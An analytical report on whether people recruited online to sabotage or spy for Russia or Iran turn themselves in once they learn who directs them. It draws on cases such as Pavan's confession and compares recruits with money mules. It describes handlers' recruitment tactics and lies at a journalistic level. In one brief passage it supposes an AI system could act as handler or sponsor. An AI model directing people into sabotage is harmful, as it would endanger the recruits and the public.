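# Do deceived recruits turn themselves in when they learn who directs them?

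## Who are these recruits, and what counts as turning oneself in?

A low-level agent is an untrained person who carries out one or a few hostile tasks for a foreign state, such as photographing a military site, defacing a monument or setting fire to a vehicle. The agent usually works for money and takes instructions from someone they have met only online. The press often calls such people "disposable agents". Cases have multiplied in Europe since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In September 2025, Germany's federal criminal police (BKA) and three intelligence services issued a joint warning about people who commit crimes for little pay, often without knowing who ordered the crimes or what purpose the crimes serve (BKA, 2025).

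A deceived recruit who works out what they have joined can go to the police or keep quiet. Money mules, who move criminal money through their own accounts for someone else, face much the same choice, sometimes after believing they were only doing a friend a favour. The choice might be different if the orders turned out to come from an AI system.

In this report, a recruit is anyone who accepts tasks from someone they met online or through an acquaintance, whether or not they know whom the tasks serve. The handler assigns the tasks and pays the recruit, usually under a false name. The sponsor is the state, criminal group or AI system the handler acts for. An AI could be both handler and sponsor.

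### Recruitment by chat

Recruitment often starts with a job advertisement. In 2026, reporters from the independent outlet Vot Tak posed as job seekers in Telegram job chats. The notices there promised an "easy side job" or "simple technical work", according to The Insider's *Telegram recruiters seek saboteurs in EU countries, offering $3,000 for arson attacks*. The recruiters brought up crimes only in private messages, along with price lists and a demand for video proof. One proposed scouting near a NATO training ground and then burning a military vehicle. Vot Tak counted more than 20 million such notices in the first months of 2026. Accounts that lasted a few days posted them in bulk, and the count does not show how many people answered.

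OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), an earlier undercover investigation, followed one of these chats almost to the first job. Journalists from several European outlets posed as a 26-year-old Russian-speaking Estonian who wanted to supplement his part-time wage. They wrote to a Telegram account called "Privet Bot", which the largest pro-Russian channel linked to the Wagner mercenary group had advertised to its 550,000 subscribers. The recruiter asked for a name, proof of identity and military experience, set a trial task to film, and promised cryptocurrency once a mission was done. Despite the account's name, a person seems to have written most of the messages. Nobody has tied the account to an attack, but officials from four of the five security agencies the reporters consulted said the transcript closely resembled cases they had handled.

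The recruitment advertisements in the two investigations revealed different amounts about the cause. The channel's advertisement invited readers to join a fight against Ukraine's allies, over footage of fires supposedly set by saboteurs, so anyone who answered it had a fair idea of the cause. A notice for simple technical work doesn't reveal the cause. Both recruits might end up with the same task, but only the one who answered the notice for technical work would have much left to learn about the cause behind it.

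Recruiters also watch pro-Kremlin channels for promising users, and Urbancik (2025), in *Putin's secret terror in Germany*, warns that a single like can be enough to attract their attention. Other recruits come through relatives and friends, or through prisons and criminal gangs, according to UNN's *Russia created a network for hybrid warfare against the EU*, a press account of a think-tank report. Some recruits are not deceived at all. The Kyiv Post's *Russia Turns to Vulnerable Recruits as Europe Shuts Down Traditional Spy Networks* describes how officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, stopped a Moscow student at an airport and told him to cooperate or face up to 15 years in prison. He knew whom he was working for, so his case doesn't show what deceived recruits do when they find out.

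The German government told parliament that recruits are usually paid in cryptocurrency or through online payment services, but it classified its answer on typical sums (Bundestag, *Einsatz und Gefährdungslage durch sogenannte Wegwerfagenten (Low Level Agenten)*, 2026). Recruiters offered the undercover reporters $1,500 to $3,000 for an arson attack and $10,000 for a tank, but the reporters never did the work, so these figures are promises, not payments. German agencies describe the payments as small.

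### Why Russia hires strangers

The standard explanation for Russia's online hiring is that it lost its professional spies. In a speech Reuters reported in November 2022, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said European governments had expelled more than 600 Russian officials that year, over 400 of whom were judged to be spies. By October 2024 he put the number of expelled diplomats at more than 750, a great majority of them spies, according to the BBC's *Russia on mission to cause mayhem on UK streets, warns MI5*. The German government also links online hiring to the expulsions, and to stricter visa rules. KCSI's *A new era of Russian sabotage* adds cheap communications technology as a second cause and calls the result a "gig economy" model of sabotage.

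This seems right but incomplete, and it rests largely on timing and on the judgement of Western officials. The German government says hiring strangers is very cheap and low-risk, which would appeal even to an intelligence service that still had all its officers. An Estonian security expert whom OCCRP interviewed called the method "trash fishing", in which few attempts succeed but each costs almost nothing. If that is correct, a handler loses little when one recruit walks away or talks, and has little reason to work at keeping any particular recruit loyal.

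*Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) examined 145 low-level agents. Most were men, typically in their mid-thirties, and Ukrainians, Russians, Moldovans and Bulgarians were heavily overrepresented. More than a third took part in several operations, so calling them "disposable" is somewhat overstated. ICCT's *Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus*, the report behind UNN's article, concentrates on socially marginalised, often Russian-speaking residents of Europe. It identified 131 perpetrators, at least 35 of them with a criminal past. Its researchers had raised the total to 172 by early 2026, according to The Insider's *Number of Russia-linked hybrid attacks in Europe has increased sharply since mid-2025*.

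Both datasets count only people who were identified. They might miss the recruits this report is about, those who accepted a task, changed their minds and quietly told the police.

### Money mules

Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues (2026), in *Lived experiences of money muling*, a study for the British Home Office, define money muling as moving the proceeds of crime through one's own financial accounts on behalf of criminals, sometimes for payment. Some mules know what they are doing, others don't, and some feel they have no choice. (People whose accounts a thief has taken over without their knowledge are a separate category. They accepted nothing, so they are not recruits.)

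Investigators sort mules into three levels, described in *Money Mules*, a guide from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). An unwitting mule doesn't know a crime is taking place and may believe the request comes from an employer or a romantic partner. A witting mule continues despite warning signs, which may include a direct warning from bank staff. A complicit mule takes part knowingly and may recruit others. Witting mules generally start as unwitting ones. This shift matters here because an unwitting mule who becomes suspicious and then makes another transfer has passed up a chance to report.

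The same three words apply to saboteurs, but what there is to discover differs. What a mule discovers is usually that the work is criminal. Someone asked to burn a truck already knows it is a crime, but may not know that a foreign state wants it burned. "Discovery" therefore means the moment when a recruit learns, or comes to believe, what the work is or whom it serves.

The two groups are worth comparing mainly because far more is known about how mules get out. Both act on someone else's instructions, often for money and often under a false account of the purpose. Both are easy to replace, and both are at least partly guilty, which makes going to the police risky. A British police officer told Jeffreson and colleagues that a mule is technically an offender but also a victim. In the United States, IC3 warned that mules may face prison, a fine or community service even if they were unwitting.

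One limit of the comparison is how people are recruited. Jeffreson and colleagues surveyed 99 people who had acted as mules. Of the 251 activities they reported, 80% began with a request from a friend, partner or relative, and only 10% came through someone they had not known beforehand. Recruitment by a stranger on Telegram looks very different, but the survey counted people known only online as friends and partners, so the gap is probably narrower than these figures suggest. The sample was also small, and it was unrepresentative because the researchers included only people who had said they would be willing to move money in hypothetical cases.

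Penalties also differ, more in practice than in law. US law allows up to 30 years in prison for some of the charges a mule can face. But of the 99 British mules, 3% said they had been arrested or charged and 13% said their bank had closed an account, while 30% reported no consequences. British police sometimes only send a notice telling the person to stop. Germany has made its penalties for foreign agents harsher. Since April 2026, the ordinary sentence for working for a foreign intelligence service has been six months to ten years in prison, whereas previously a court could impose a fine.

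Mules also have a bank, which monitors their account, may freeze it, and is an obvious place to call if they are worried. Saboteurs can tell only the police or the security service. This probably makes reporting easier for mules, but the bank often detects them before they report, which complicates any count of those who came forward.

### Four acts that look alike

A news report that someone "went to the police" or "cooperated with investigators" could refer to any of four things:

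- Reporting an approach. Someone receives an offer, turns it down or ignores it, and tells the authorities.
- Self-reporting before doing anything. The person has accepted the work, and perhaps taken money or instructions, but goes to the authorities with the task undone.
- Self-reporting after the act. The photographs are sent or the money has moved, nobody has caught the recruit yet, and the recruit comes forward anyway.
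- Confessing after arrest. The police already have the person, who then explains what happened and may name the handler.

Only self-reports, made before or after the act, show whether deceived recruits turn themselves in. Someone who reports being approached has no involvement to admit. A suspect who confesses can no longer stay undetected, so the confession is weak evidence of what they would have done if no one had suspected them.

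Public campaigns mostly address the recruiter's approach. The BKA and its partners ask social media users to report offers instead of responding to them. The government later told the Bundestag that the campaign had achieved its aim because it had attracted public attention, which is a fairly lenient standard. It gave no number of reports, and even a large number would not have shown what people do after accepting an offer.

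A mule who answers the bank's questions is like a recruit who confesses after arrest. Even a helpful reply isn't a self-report, because the bank made contact first. Bank staff told Jeffreson and colleagues that unwitting mules tend to reply and send evidence such as screenshots of their chats, while those they presume to be witting go silent. (This is probably partly circular, if banks treat silence as a sign of guilt.) Other mules in the study, including some who had backed out before completing a transfer, contacted the police unprompted and found the experience helpful. One whom the police contacted after an account freeze called it "traumatic".

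Some cases are hard to classify. One mule was at the bank about a relative's healthcare when staff pointed out that the name on a recent transaction was not that of the former colleague who had asked for help. The mule had not come to report anything, and the bank had not yet accused anyone. Mules who simply stopped are easier to classify. Several made the transfers they had agreed to, heard no more from the recruiter and told nobody, so they left the scheme without reporting themselves.

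### From acceptance to report

A recruit who self-reports has first accepted the work and then discovered what it is or whom it serves. Other recruits may never find out, may find out and say nothing, or may be caught by the police or the bank before they report.

The self-report rate is the share who self-report among recruits who make the discovery before being caught. Multiplying it by the share who get that far gives the figure for all deceived recruits:

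share of all recruits who self-report = share who make the discovery before being caught × self-report rate

The formula assumes that nobody turns themselves in without first learning who directs them, which is reasonable if a strong suspicion counts as learning. The formula leaves out people who understood everything from the start, since they had nothing to discover.

In an invented example, handlers in one country deceive 200 recruits, 80 of whom discover the truth before being caught, and 8 of those 80 go to the police. The self-report rate is 10%, and the share of all recruits who report is 4% (0.4 × 0.1). In a second country, handlers also deceive 200 recruits, but only 20 discover the truth before being caught, and 8 of those 20 go to the police. The self-report rate is 40%, but the share of all recruits who report is still 4% (0.1 × 0.4).

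Eight people turn themselves in to the police in each country. In the first, most recruits who learn the truth don't report it, and a promise of leniency might bring more of them forward. In the second, recruits who learn the truth report fairly often, but hardly any learn it, so the police would probably do better to tell recruits who directs them.

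## Did the recruits know who was directing them, and when did they find out?

Most of the recruits researchers have identified apparently knew they were working for Russia. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and GLOBSEC, a think tank in Bratislava, studied 131 perpetrators and 110 Russian-linked attacks and plots in Europe from January 2022 to July 2025. According to Daly's press account of the study, *Russia’s Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks*, more than half of the perpetrators "knew exactly who they were working for" and 23 held pro-Kremlin views.

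More than half of the 131 people, or at least 66, knew they were working for Russia. Only 23 were sympathisers, so at least 43 people seem to have knowingly worked for Russia without any particular liking for it. This is some evidence against the idea that learning of Russia's role is enough to send a recruit to the police. The evidence is weak because people unwilling to work for Russia probably turned the job down and never entered the dataset.

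Neither Daly nor ICCT, in its own summary of the study, explains what the researchers accepted as proof that someone knew who was directing them. The wording is also ambiguous, since a recruit may know which local gangster hired him but not that the gangster has a client in Moscow. In one case that ICCT reconstructed from court records, the assignment passed through at least five intermediaries before it reached a heavily indebted 21-year-old with "no knowledge of the wider context".

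Reporters working from individual case files face the same difficulty. *Puppets from the Telegram* (2024), a joint investigation by NGL.media and Latvian, Polish and Estonian outlets, covers a Latvian network whose client used the name "Alexander". Two members, Martins Griķis and Sergejs Hodonovičs, confessed to spying for the Russian secret services, and the reporters conclude from this that both knew who they were working for. A third, who had set fire to a building in Kyiv a month before the full-scale invasion, testified that he knew nothing of Alexander's ties to Russian intelligence.

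Neither confessions nor denials are very reliable. Suspects have an obvious reason to deny knowing who directed them, and those who confess may be accepting the prosecutors' account of something they only half understood at the time. The Latvian secret service says Alexander was linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, but the Latvian case file contains no evidence that he worked for it. If investigators with access to phones and payment records couldn't document the link, a recruit probably couldn't have been certain of it.

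The figure of "more than half" also doesn't show when recruits learned about Russia's role. The denominator of the self-report rate should include someone who found out after his third task and then did a fourth without turning himself in, but not someone who knew when he took the job, because he was never deceived. A dataset that records only whether a person knew would not distinguish the two.

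ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) updates the same researchers' earlier work to cover 172 people. It gives more detail on who knew, but no new overall share. Of the 26 people with a clear pro-Kremlin stance, all but one knew that they were acting for Russian intelligence, "unlike many others". The 25 perpetrators aged 21 or under were often unaware of the true client. Awareness therefore seems to vary a lot with age and conviction, which a single percentage for all recruits doesn't show.

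The Leiden University dataset doesn't settle whether the recruits knew who was directing them or when they found out. *Russia's disposable agents* (Schuurman, 2025) covered 127 agents, and the published version, *Russia's low-level agents*, covers 145. Both use descriptive and inferential statistics to examine who the agents were, what they did and where, and then social network analysis (mapping who deals with whom) to reconstruct how the networks were organised. Neither abstract mentions any measure of what the agents knew.

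Schuurman's network analysis describes strongly hierarchical and compartmentalised networks. Intelligence officers appear to work through handlers and intermediaries, so an agent at the bottom may know only one contact, under a false name. The officers were sometimes careless, and their mistakes exposed direct links between agents and Russian intelligence, but the agents themselves may not have noticed these mistakes.

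Officials in Ukraine describe an even more knowing group. In June 2025 a spokesman for the SBU, Ukraine's security service, told the Financial Times that it had arrested over 700 people for espionage, arson or planned bombings since the spring of 2024, including 175 minors. The New Times' *FT* (2025), an independent Russian magazine's summary of the interview, reports him as saying that most had acted knowingly, though handlers had tricked some. "Knowingly" could mean that they knew they were committing a crime, or that they knew it was for Russia. The two are hard to separate in wartime Ukraine, because few clients other than Russia would want an army recruitment office set on fire. The SBU also builds the cases against these people, which gives it some reason to believe they understood what they were doing.

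All these counts probably understate how common deception is. The least informed recruits are likely to be the ones who do small jobs, and police rarely catch people for those. According to ICCT, German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 but seldom identified the perpetrators. In one Polish network, a single teenager brought in about fifty candidates for paid tasks, but only 16 people stood trial.

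The data on foiled plots are also incomplete. *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe* (Vlasenko, 2025) reports that the original study includes 21 of them, and that its researchers think the true number is significantly higher because intelligence services don't always disclose such cases. A service might well prefer to keep a plot secret if the plot failed because a recruit talked.

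Perhaps half of the recruits in the EU did not know at first that Russia was behind the work, but this is a rough guess, and a third or two-thirds would fit the evidence about as well. The share is probably lower in Ukraine.

### What handlers lie about

Handlers may lie about the sponsor, the purpose of the work, or an object the recruit has to carry. Many recruits hear more than one of these lies.

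In the network around Maksym Leha, the handler hid who was sponsoring the work. Leha, 22, had moved from Poltava, Ukraine, to Warsaw shortly before the full-scale invasion. In February 2022 he answered a Telegram advertisement that offered money for drawing hashtags, and came into contact with a man who called himself Andrii, who assigned the tasks, introduced members to one another and paid them. The work ranged from graffiti to hidden cameras, and the group eventually planned to blow up a railway line that carried military equipment to Ukraine. In December 2023 a court in Lublin sentenced 14 of the 16 defendants, including Leha, who received six years. When NGL.media published its investigation in July 2024, nobody had identified Andrii.

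The reporters don't say outright whether the members knew that Russia was behind Andrii, but they do say that none of the members had a criminal past or anti-Ukrainian views. One, a 44-year-old Ukrainian, had spent a year and a half in the military operation against Russian-backed forces in eastern Ukraine. He wrote to Andrii asking for work and received an order for seven anti-war graffiti at $50 each. His mother told the reporters that he had always been against Russia. She is not a neutral witness, but the anti-war slogans would have given him little reason to suspect that Russia was involved.

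In the Kyiv region in 2026, a Russian handler claimed to work for Ukraine. According to the SBU's account in UA.News' *Russia recruited teenagers to carry out sabotage operations in the Kyiv region*, two boys aged 16 and 17 thought they had met girls in Telegram dating chats. After the girls stopped replying, a man contacted the boys, introduced himself as an SBU officer and claimed that the girls were under arrest for treason. He said the boys could be charged as accomplices, but offered to let them "help the investigation" instead. The 17-year-old set fire to several trucks at a logistics company. The real SBU then detained him, and he faces up to ten years in prison.

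This lie is unusually effective at keeping a recruit away from the police. Someone who believes his handler is a security officer also believes the authorities already know what he is doing, so he sees nothing to report. The lie is also easy to expose, since either boy could have called the SBU's public hotline and asked about the officer. In its account, the SBU doesn't say when the boys learned the truth, or whether the 17-year-old learned it before his arrest.

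In Britain, some recruits may have believed they were serving their own cause. According to ICCT, Russian-backed Telegram channels posed as far-right groups and offered money for burning police vehicles and for videos of vandalism against mosques. Anyone who accepted knew the work was criminal, probably approved of it, and was mistaken only about who was paying.

A lie about the purpose of the work makes it look harmless. One of the teenagers in Leha's network bought video cameras for the group, and Andrii assured him that they were for security at a new shop in Warsaw. The teenager gave the cameras to Leha, and the two later travelled to Rzeszów in south-eastern Poland, where they installed one near the airport through which Western military aid reached Ukraine. The story about the shop was plausible when he bought the cameras, but much less so when he helped install one near an airport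 in another city.

Two friends in Kharkiv, aged 15 and 16, believed they were playing a game when they monitored air-defence positions and sent what they found to an FSB handler. The SBU detained them in December 2024 and says the Russian military used the information for airstrikes on their city, according to The New Times.

Some people who help a sabotage network never think of themselves as doing a task at all. Griķis, one of the two Latvians who confessed, borrowed the payment cards of fellow students at a naval school. He used their accounts to convert cryptocurrency into euros, and then paid the agents. This made his classmates money mules for a sabotage network, apparently without their knowing it. (One of the network's intermediaries had until recently made a living by recruiting ordinary money mules.)

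A handler's lie about what a recruit is carrying can get the recruit killed. Ukrainian officials told the Financial Times that Russian handlers had moved from ordering arson to using Ukrainians as unwitting suicide bombers. In Ivano-Frankivsk, in western Ukraine, a handler recruited two boys aged 15 and 17 for an attack, and one of them died when the bomb exploded. The SBU says someone set it off remotely. In another case in the same city, a handler told a 15-year-old girl to make a bomb and take it to a park. She would have known what she was carrying, but the SBU says the FSB meant to detonate the bomb while she was still beside it, so the lie was about her own part in the plan.

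A recruit who sees through a lie about the purpose of his task can often work out roughly who the sponsor is. Once he realises that the cameras are there to film military supplies for Ukraine, there are few likely sponsors. A lie about the sponsor can last much longer, because a recruit who knows he is setting fire to a truck can't tell from the task who is paying for it.

### How recruits find out

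The cases show several routes to discovery, and they differ in how much they reveal and how early:

- Harsher tasks. Handlers often started people on small, simple jobs and then raised both the difficulty and the pay, ICCT found. Hodonovičs was looking for marijuana on Telegram when an intermediary offered him money to paint a wall in Tallinn, which turned out to belong to NATO's cyber defence centre. A later job was to photograph a Latvian military airfield. He kept a handwritten page of instructions headed "Mission, Lielvarde military airfield", so by then he can't have thought that this was street art. He did the job anyway.
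- Missing pay. Recruits often don't receive what the handler promised, according to experts at a Warsaw workshop whose discussions form the basis of RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*. The 18-year-old who burned an IKEA store in Vilnius got a used car instead of €10,000. An unpaid recruit learns that the handler is a cheat, which is some way short of learning that the handler works for Russia, and he usually learns it after the act.
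- The contents of a bag, as when a recruit in the Ukrainian city of Rivne looked inside the one he was carrying.
- News reports. The graffiti in Tallinn named a Russian-speaking hacker group, and on the morning after Hodonovičs painted it, cyberattacks hit several Estonian government websites. Anyone who followed the story could have connected the two. In Poland, the discovery of the camera near Rzeszów airport also reached the media.
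- A warning from another member of the network.
- Arrest.

Several of these warnings came too late to be of use. In March 2023, the 16-year-old who had recruited the teenager who bought the cameras in Poland rang him and told him to delete all his Telegram messages at once. He deleted them, and that evening officers from the ABW, Poland's internal security agency, came to his flat. If the call was his first clear sign of trouble, he had a few hours in which to turn himself in.

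Harsher tasks seem to be the only common route that gives a recruit days or weeks to think. But someone has to stay for a second task to notice that it is worse than the first. Most of the agents in the Leiden dataset, as far as anyone knows, did a single job. A first job that is already serious also gives no warning by comparison. News reports have a similar weakness, because about half of ICCT's perpetrators had travelled to the target country for the operation and left straight afterwards. Some of them may never have seen the local coverage. (On the other hand, an offer of a few hundred euros to cross Europe and vandalise something ought to raise questions by itself.)

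### Suspecting and not asking

Many recruits probably never clearly discover who is directing them. They notice something odd, accept a weak explanation or avoid looking for one, and carry on, much as some money mules do. Such recruits don't fit neatly into a count of those who found out and those who didn't.

The Polish teenager's testimony fits this description. His recruiter had offered him $20 for each new person he sent, and he brought about fifty candidates. He told investigators that he hadn't known what tasks the recruiter planned for them. If that is true, he earned money from the introductions without finding out what they were for. He apparently accepted Andrii's assurance about the cameras without asking further.

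Hodonovičs might not have learned the truth even if he had asked more questions. A recruit can usually ask only the handler, who will lie, or an intermediary, who may not know. In the Latvian network, the intermediary who found Hodonovičs had never met the client, and the head of Latvia's State Security Service thinks that Alexander himself may not have been a GRU officer.

Recruits also have reasons to prefer not knowing who directs them. Asking may end the easy money, and a clear answer would force them to choose between stopping and continuing knowingly. A recruit who never asked can later tell a court, more or less truthfully, that nobody told him who the client was.

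Friends probably make it easier to take a job without asking who is behind it. Roughly 90% of the perpetrators in ICCT's updated dataset acted with at least one other person, and friends played a large part in recruiting the youngest. A job that comes through a friend feels already checked, even when the friend asked no more questions than anyone else. Having a friend involved could also make recruits more suspicious, since two people can compare what they know and one of them may get nervous. The published cases don't show which happens more often.

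The self-report rate therefore depends heavily on how much suspicion counts as discovery. Suppose handlers deceive 100 recruits. Before the police catch them, 10 become certain that they are working for Russia, another 40 seriously suspect it, and 5 of these 50 turn themselves in. The self-report rate is 10% if serious suspicion counts as discovery, but 50% if only certainty counts and all five were certain.

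Real cases are harder to sort than this, because suspicion leaves few traces. A recruit who goes to the police will normally explain what made him suspicious and when, but one who had the same suspicion, said nothing and was later arrested has good reason to claim that he noticed nothing. Case files therefore tend to record the suspicions of people who reported and miss those of people who didn't, which makes reporting look more common among suspicious recruits than it is.

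## What happened when recruits did go to the authorities?

The best-documented recruit to turn himself in is Laken Pavan, a Canadian. In May 2024, when he was 17, he asked a hotel receptionist in Warsaw to call the police, and he told the officers who came that he was working for the FSB. *The Bitcoin trail revealing how Russia pressured a teen to spy* (Saito, Koper and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the case from more than 1,400 pages of Polish court documents, including over 300 messages between Pavan and his handler.

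Nobody had deceived him about the sponsor, so his case is imperfect evidence on whether deceived recruits turn themselves in. FSB officers recruited him face to face in Russian-occupied Donetsk, and he knew whom he was working for before he reached Europe. But no other case shows in as much detail how a recruit came to confess, what he lost by confessing and what investigators could do with the confession.

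### How Pavan came to confess

Accounts differ on how he ended up in Donetsk. The Polish broadcaster Telewizja Polska reported that he travelled to Ukraine for a humanitarian job he had seen on Telegram, but that the job was fake and Russian agents met him and threatened him and his family. (A copy of that report survives in *Russian espionage*, a thread on a Canadian forum.) CBC News' *Canadian teen recruited to spy for Russia, now sitting in Polish jail* (2025) also reports that he went there to volunteer for an aid group.

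According to the court documents, Pavan had argued for months in pro-Moscow Telegram groups that Russia's war was justified, and had asked people there about fighting for Russian forces in Donetsk. On 16 April 2024 he flew from Vancouver to Moscow via Istanbul, then hired a driver to take him to occupied Donetsk. He stayed with the Interbrigades, a pro-Russian volunteer group, and helped rebuild a school, so the aid work was real. He also tried to enlist, but the army rejected him because he was two months short of 18. This account is more credible than the one about a bogus job because it rests partly on chat logs from before his arrest.

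In late April, police in Donetsk arrested him while he was out drinking. He later told Polish prosecutors that men who said they were from the FSB questioned him, put a bag over his head and drove him somewhere else to question him again. They finally took him to a hotel, where at least six FSB officers and a man from Russia's foreign intelligence service interrogated him over several days. Then they told him to go back to Europe, hide that he had been in Russia, travel around and take photographs. He was later to join the Ukrainian army, although he spoke no Ukrainian, Russian or Polish. In return they promised him Russian citizenship and an apartment, and said they would kill him if he refused.

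Most of this comes from Pavan, who had reason to stress the threats. An American he met in Donetsk, who had fled criminal charges at home and now serves in the Russian army, told the reporters that the espionage allegations made no sense. But the American saw only Pavan's time in Donetsk, and the later messages and payments are hard to explain if Pavan had no handler.

The officers introduced him to that handler, a man he knew only as "Slon", Russian for elephant. Pavan reached Copenhagen on 14 May and wrote to Slon every day, mostly about practical matters. He mentioned that he had got to know an American defence contractor, and Slon encouraged him to keep the man talking. By his own account Pavan had left Donetsk with $2,000 in cash, but he soon ran short and asked his mother for money. When she asked who was paying for the trip, he didn't answer. On 20 and 21 May Slon sent him bitcoin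 worth a little over $500.

CBC News reports that the FSB sent Pavan to Poland to spy on its military, but in the messages Pavan suggested Poland himself, because it was cheaper and he could turn bitcoin into cash more easily there. He landed in Warsaw on 21 May, exchanged his last messages with Slon the next day, and was in police custody twelve hours after that.

By then, probably two to three weeks had passed since he agreed to work for the FSB, and he had spent eight days in countries where he could safely have gone to the police. He had taken the money and told Slon about at least one person he had met. The court documents contain no sign that he ever obtained or passed on sensitive information, so this was close to a case of a recruit reporting himself without having done the task.

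The Polish broadcaster's account differs slightly. It says police came to the hotel because of a disturbance, and Pavan, who was drunk, then declared that he worked for Russian intelligence and wanted to tell them everything. This matters little for the classification because, whoever called the police, the officers had no reason to suspect him of spying until he told them.

### What moved him, and what it cost

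Pavan was drunk and suddenly afraid, according to the court documents, and the Polish broadcaster says he feared for his life. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why he went to the authorities when he did. The FSB had threatened to kill him in Donetsk weeks earlier, and he could have gone to the police in Copenhagen. A missed payment doesn't explain the timing either, because Slon's bitcoin had arrived a day or two before.

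The last exchange may have been the trigger. Slon reminded Pavan to apply for a new passport and suggested he contact his father and his old military commander. Pavan had been an army reservist in Canada, and he idolised his father, who had served in Afghanistan. Drawing his father into the work might have frightened him more than any of Slon's earlier requests. This is only a guess, because the messages don't show what Slon wanted from either man. Pavan may simply have been alone, broke and drunk.

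Whatever made him confess, it was not learning who was directing him. The case suggests that a recruit can know who the sponsor is for weeks, dislike the arrangement and have easy access to the police, and still need some other prompt to confess.

The reports of his sentence are easier to reconcile. Saito and colleagues say that a Polish court gave him 20 months in December 2024. The Polish broadcaster says he got eight months and had already served seven, so he would be out within weeks. The longer sentence is correct. *Canadian teen jailed in Poland as Russia spy may be freed early* (Koper, 2025) reports that Pavan was still in prison in July 2025 and that the court said only that it might release him early. He was due to leave in January 2026, 20 months after his arrest. The eight-month figure probably comes from someone leaving out the year in "a year and eight months".

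Prosecutors said the usual minimum was five years, and that Pavan got less because he was young, admitted his guilt and cooperated. Recruits whom the authorities caught have often got longer sentences. A court in Wrocław gave a 51-year-old Ukrainian eight years for preparing to set fire to buildings there, according to CP24's *A Ukrainian man is sentenced to 8 years in Poland* (2025). A Colombian who burned three buses at a Prague depot also got eight years, although he pleaded guilty (MCAC, *Czech court sentences Colombian to eight years in prison*). In Ukraine, a court gave 15 years to an army deserter whom a GRU officer had hired over a messenger app to burn railway equipment. The SBU says it caught him during his first act of sabotage.

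These sentences are harsher, but the offences were more serious, and Pavan was a minor. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian hockey player sentenced to prison for spying in Poland* describes what might be a better comparison, a 21-year-old named Sergeyev. A Russian intelligence official recruited him on Telegram. He photographed Polish and NATO military sites, and prosecutors said he later joined a group that meant to sabotage a train for €10,000. He pleaded guilty and got two years and 11 months, only 15 months more than Pavan, who had gone to the police after doing almost nothing.

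The charges may have differed, and two cases are too few to show how much a court reduces a sentence for coming forward. Still, a recruit who looked up Pavan's case before deciding whether to go to the police would find that Pavan spent more than a year in prison, and would see this as lenient only if he knew the sentencing rules.

### A bomb instead of paint

Two recruits in the western Ukrainian city of Rivne, Oleh and Serhiy, were deceived by their handler, unlike Pavan. They thought they had a job spraying paint, but the handler supplied a bag containing a bomb, and one of them looked inside.

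This was an unusual discovery. A recruit who finds a bomb in a bag of supposed painting supplies learns that the handler lied about the work and may be willing to kill him. He learns much less about the sponsor, although in wartime Ukraine he could make a reasonable guess. Pavan could put off his decision from day to day, but someone holding a bomb has to act at once, and most of what he could do with it endangers him or other people. Calling the police is then the safest course even for a recruit who has no objection to working for Russia.

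A report made in such circumstances would therefore be little evidence of how people behave when they learn only who the client is. The Rivne case is also weak evidence on reporting itself, because it can't count as a self-report without a firm account of what each of the two did next and of any charges that followed. If one of them alerted the police unprompted, the case would be a self-report by a deceived recruit, unlike Pavan's. If officers stopped them first, anything they said afterwards belongs with confessions after arrest.

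Looking in the bag may well have saved lives, given that other Ukrainian recruits have died. But it only helped because the recruit could open the bag and recognise what he saw. Someone carrying a sealed parcel or holding an ordinary camera gets no such warning.

### Recruits who suspected and carried on

Some Israelis whom Iran recruited online suspected their handler but kept working for him, in some cases for years. In January 2022 the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, announced charges against four women, whom Israeli media described as Jewish immigrants from Iran. A man who called himself Rambod Namdar had approached them on Facebook, posing as an Iranian Jew, and later kept in touch on WhatsApp. They sent him pictures and other information, and he paid them.

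According to DW, some of the women suspected that he was an Iranian government agent. *Four Israeli Women Arrested For Providing Intelligence To Iran* attributes the suspicion to the women generally. The two reports can't settle this difference because both rely on the same statement from the Shin Bet, the service that built the case. But if the Shin Bet is even roughly right, at least some of the women had a long time to report him and didn't.

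If only certainty counts as discovery, the self-report rate excludes these women. But they had probably worked out all that a recruit in their position could, since Namdar was very unlikely to confirm their suspicions.

A more recent Israeli case shows that threats from a handler don't reliably lead a recruit to go to the police either. Prosecutors say a young man from central Israel carried out tasks for an Iranian agent from December 2025 until about 1 March 2026 and knew from the start that the agent was hostile (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). The Times of Israel's *Two young men charged with spying for Iran*, which appears to cover the same case, reports that he gave the agent his relatives' personal details and kept in contact even after the agent sent several of them threatening messages. By the time of his arrest, he had bought a ticket to Dubai, where he planned to meet his handler.

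Pavan also faced threats, and he confessed. Two cases are too few to support a theory about the difference, for instance that a threat affects a recruit's conscience only when he has heard it in person. The Israeli account is also an indictment that no court had yet tested.

Irina Rogova's husband Igor, a Russian opposition activist, told her while they were at university that he informed for the FSB and had a separate phone for contacting a man called Yevgeny. The couple later moved to Poland, where he asked her to post a parcel, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian pro-democracy activist detained in Poland admits to working for FSB* (2025). In July 2026 a court in Sosnowiec convicted him of working for the FSB and of helping to send a package of explosive materials. It sentenced him to seven years and her to three, according to ABW's *Wyrok skazujący dla małżeństwa Rosjan* (2026).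 Polskie Radio reported that the court convicted her of aiding his espionage. Both can appeal.

She isn't a typical recruit. To report what she knew, she would have had to turn in her husband, so her silence is weak evidence of how Telegram recruits behave. But many recruits come in through friends and relatives, and for them, too, going to the police can mean turning in someone close. Igor Rogov told investigators everything only once he was in custody. He said he had thought he was "doing more good than harm", so he had apparently come to accept what he knew about his sponsor.

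Other recruits say they never knew who directed them, but it is hard to know whether to believe them. In 2025 a British jury deliberated for more than 32 hours before convicting three Bulgarians, Katrin Ivanova, Vanya Gaberova and Tihomir Ivanchev, of spying for Russia. They had said in court either that they didn't know whom they were working for or that their superiors had lied to them. According to the Associated Press report copied in *Russian espionage*, Biser Dzhambazov, who was in a relationship with both women, claimed to be an Interpol officer. If the women had fully believed him, they would have seen nothing to report, like the Ukrainian boys who took their handler for an SBU officer.

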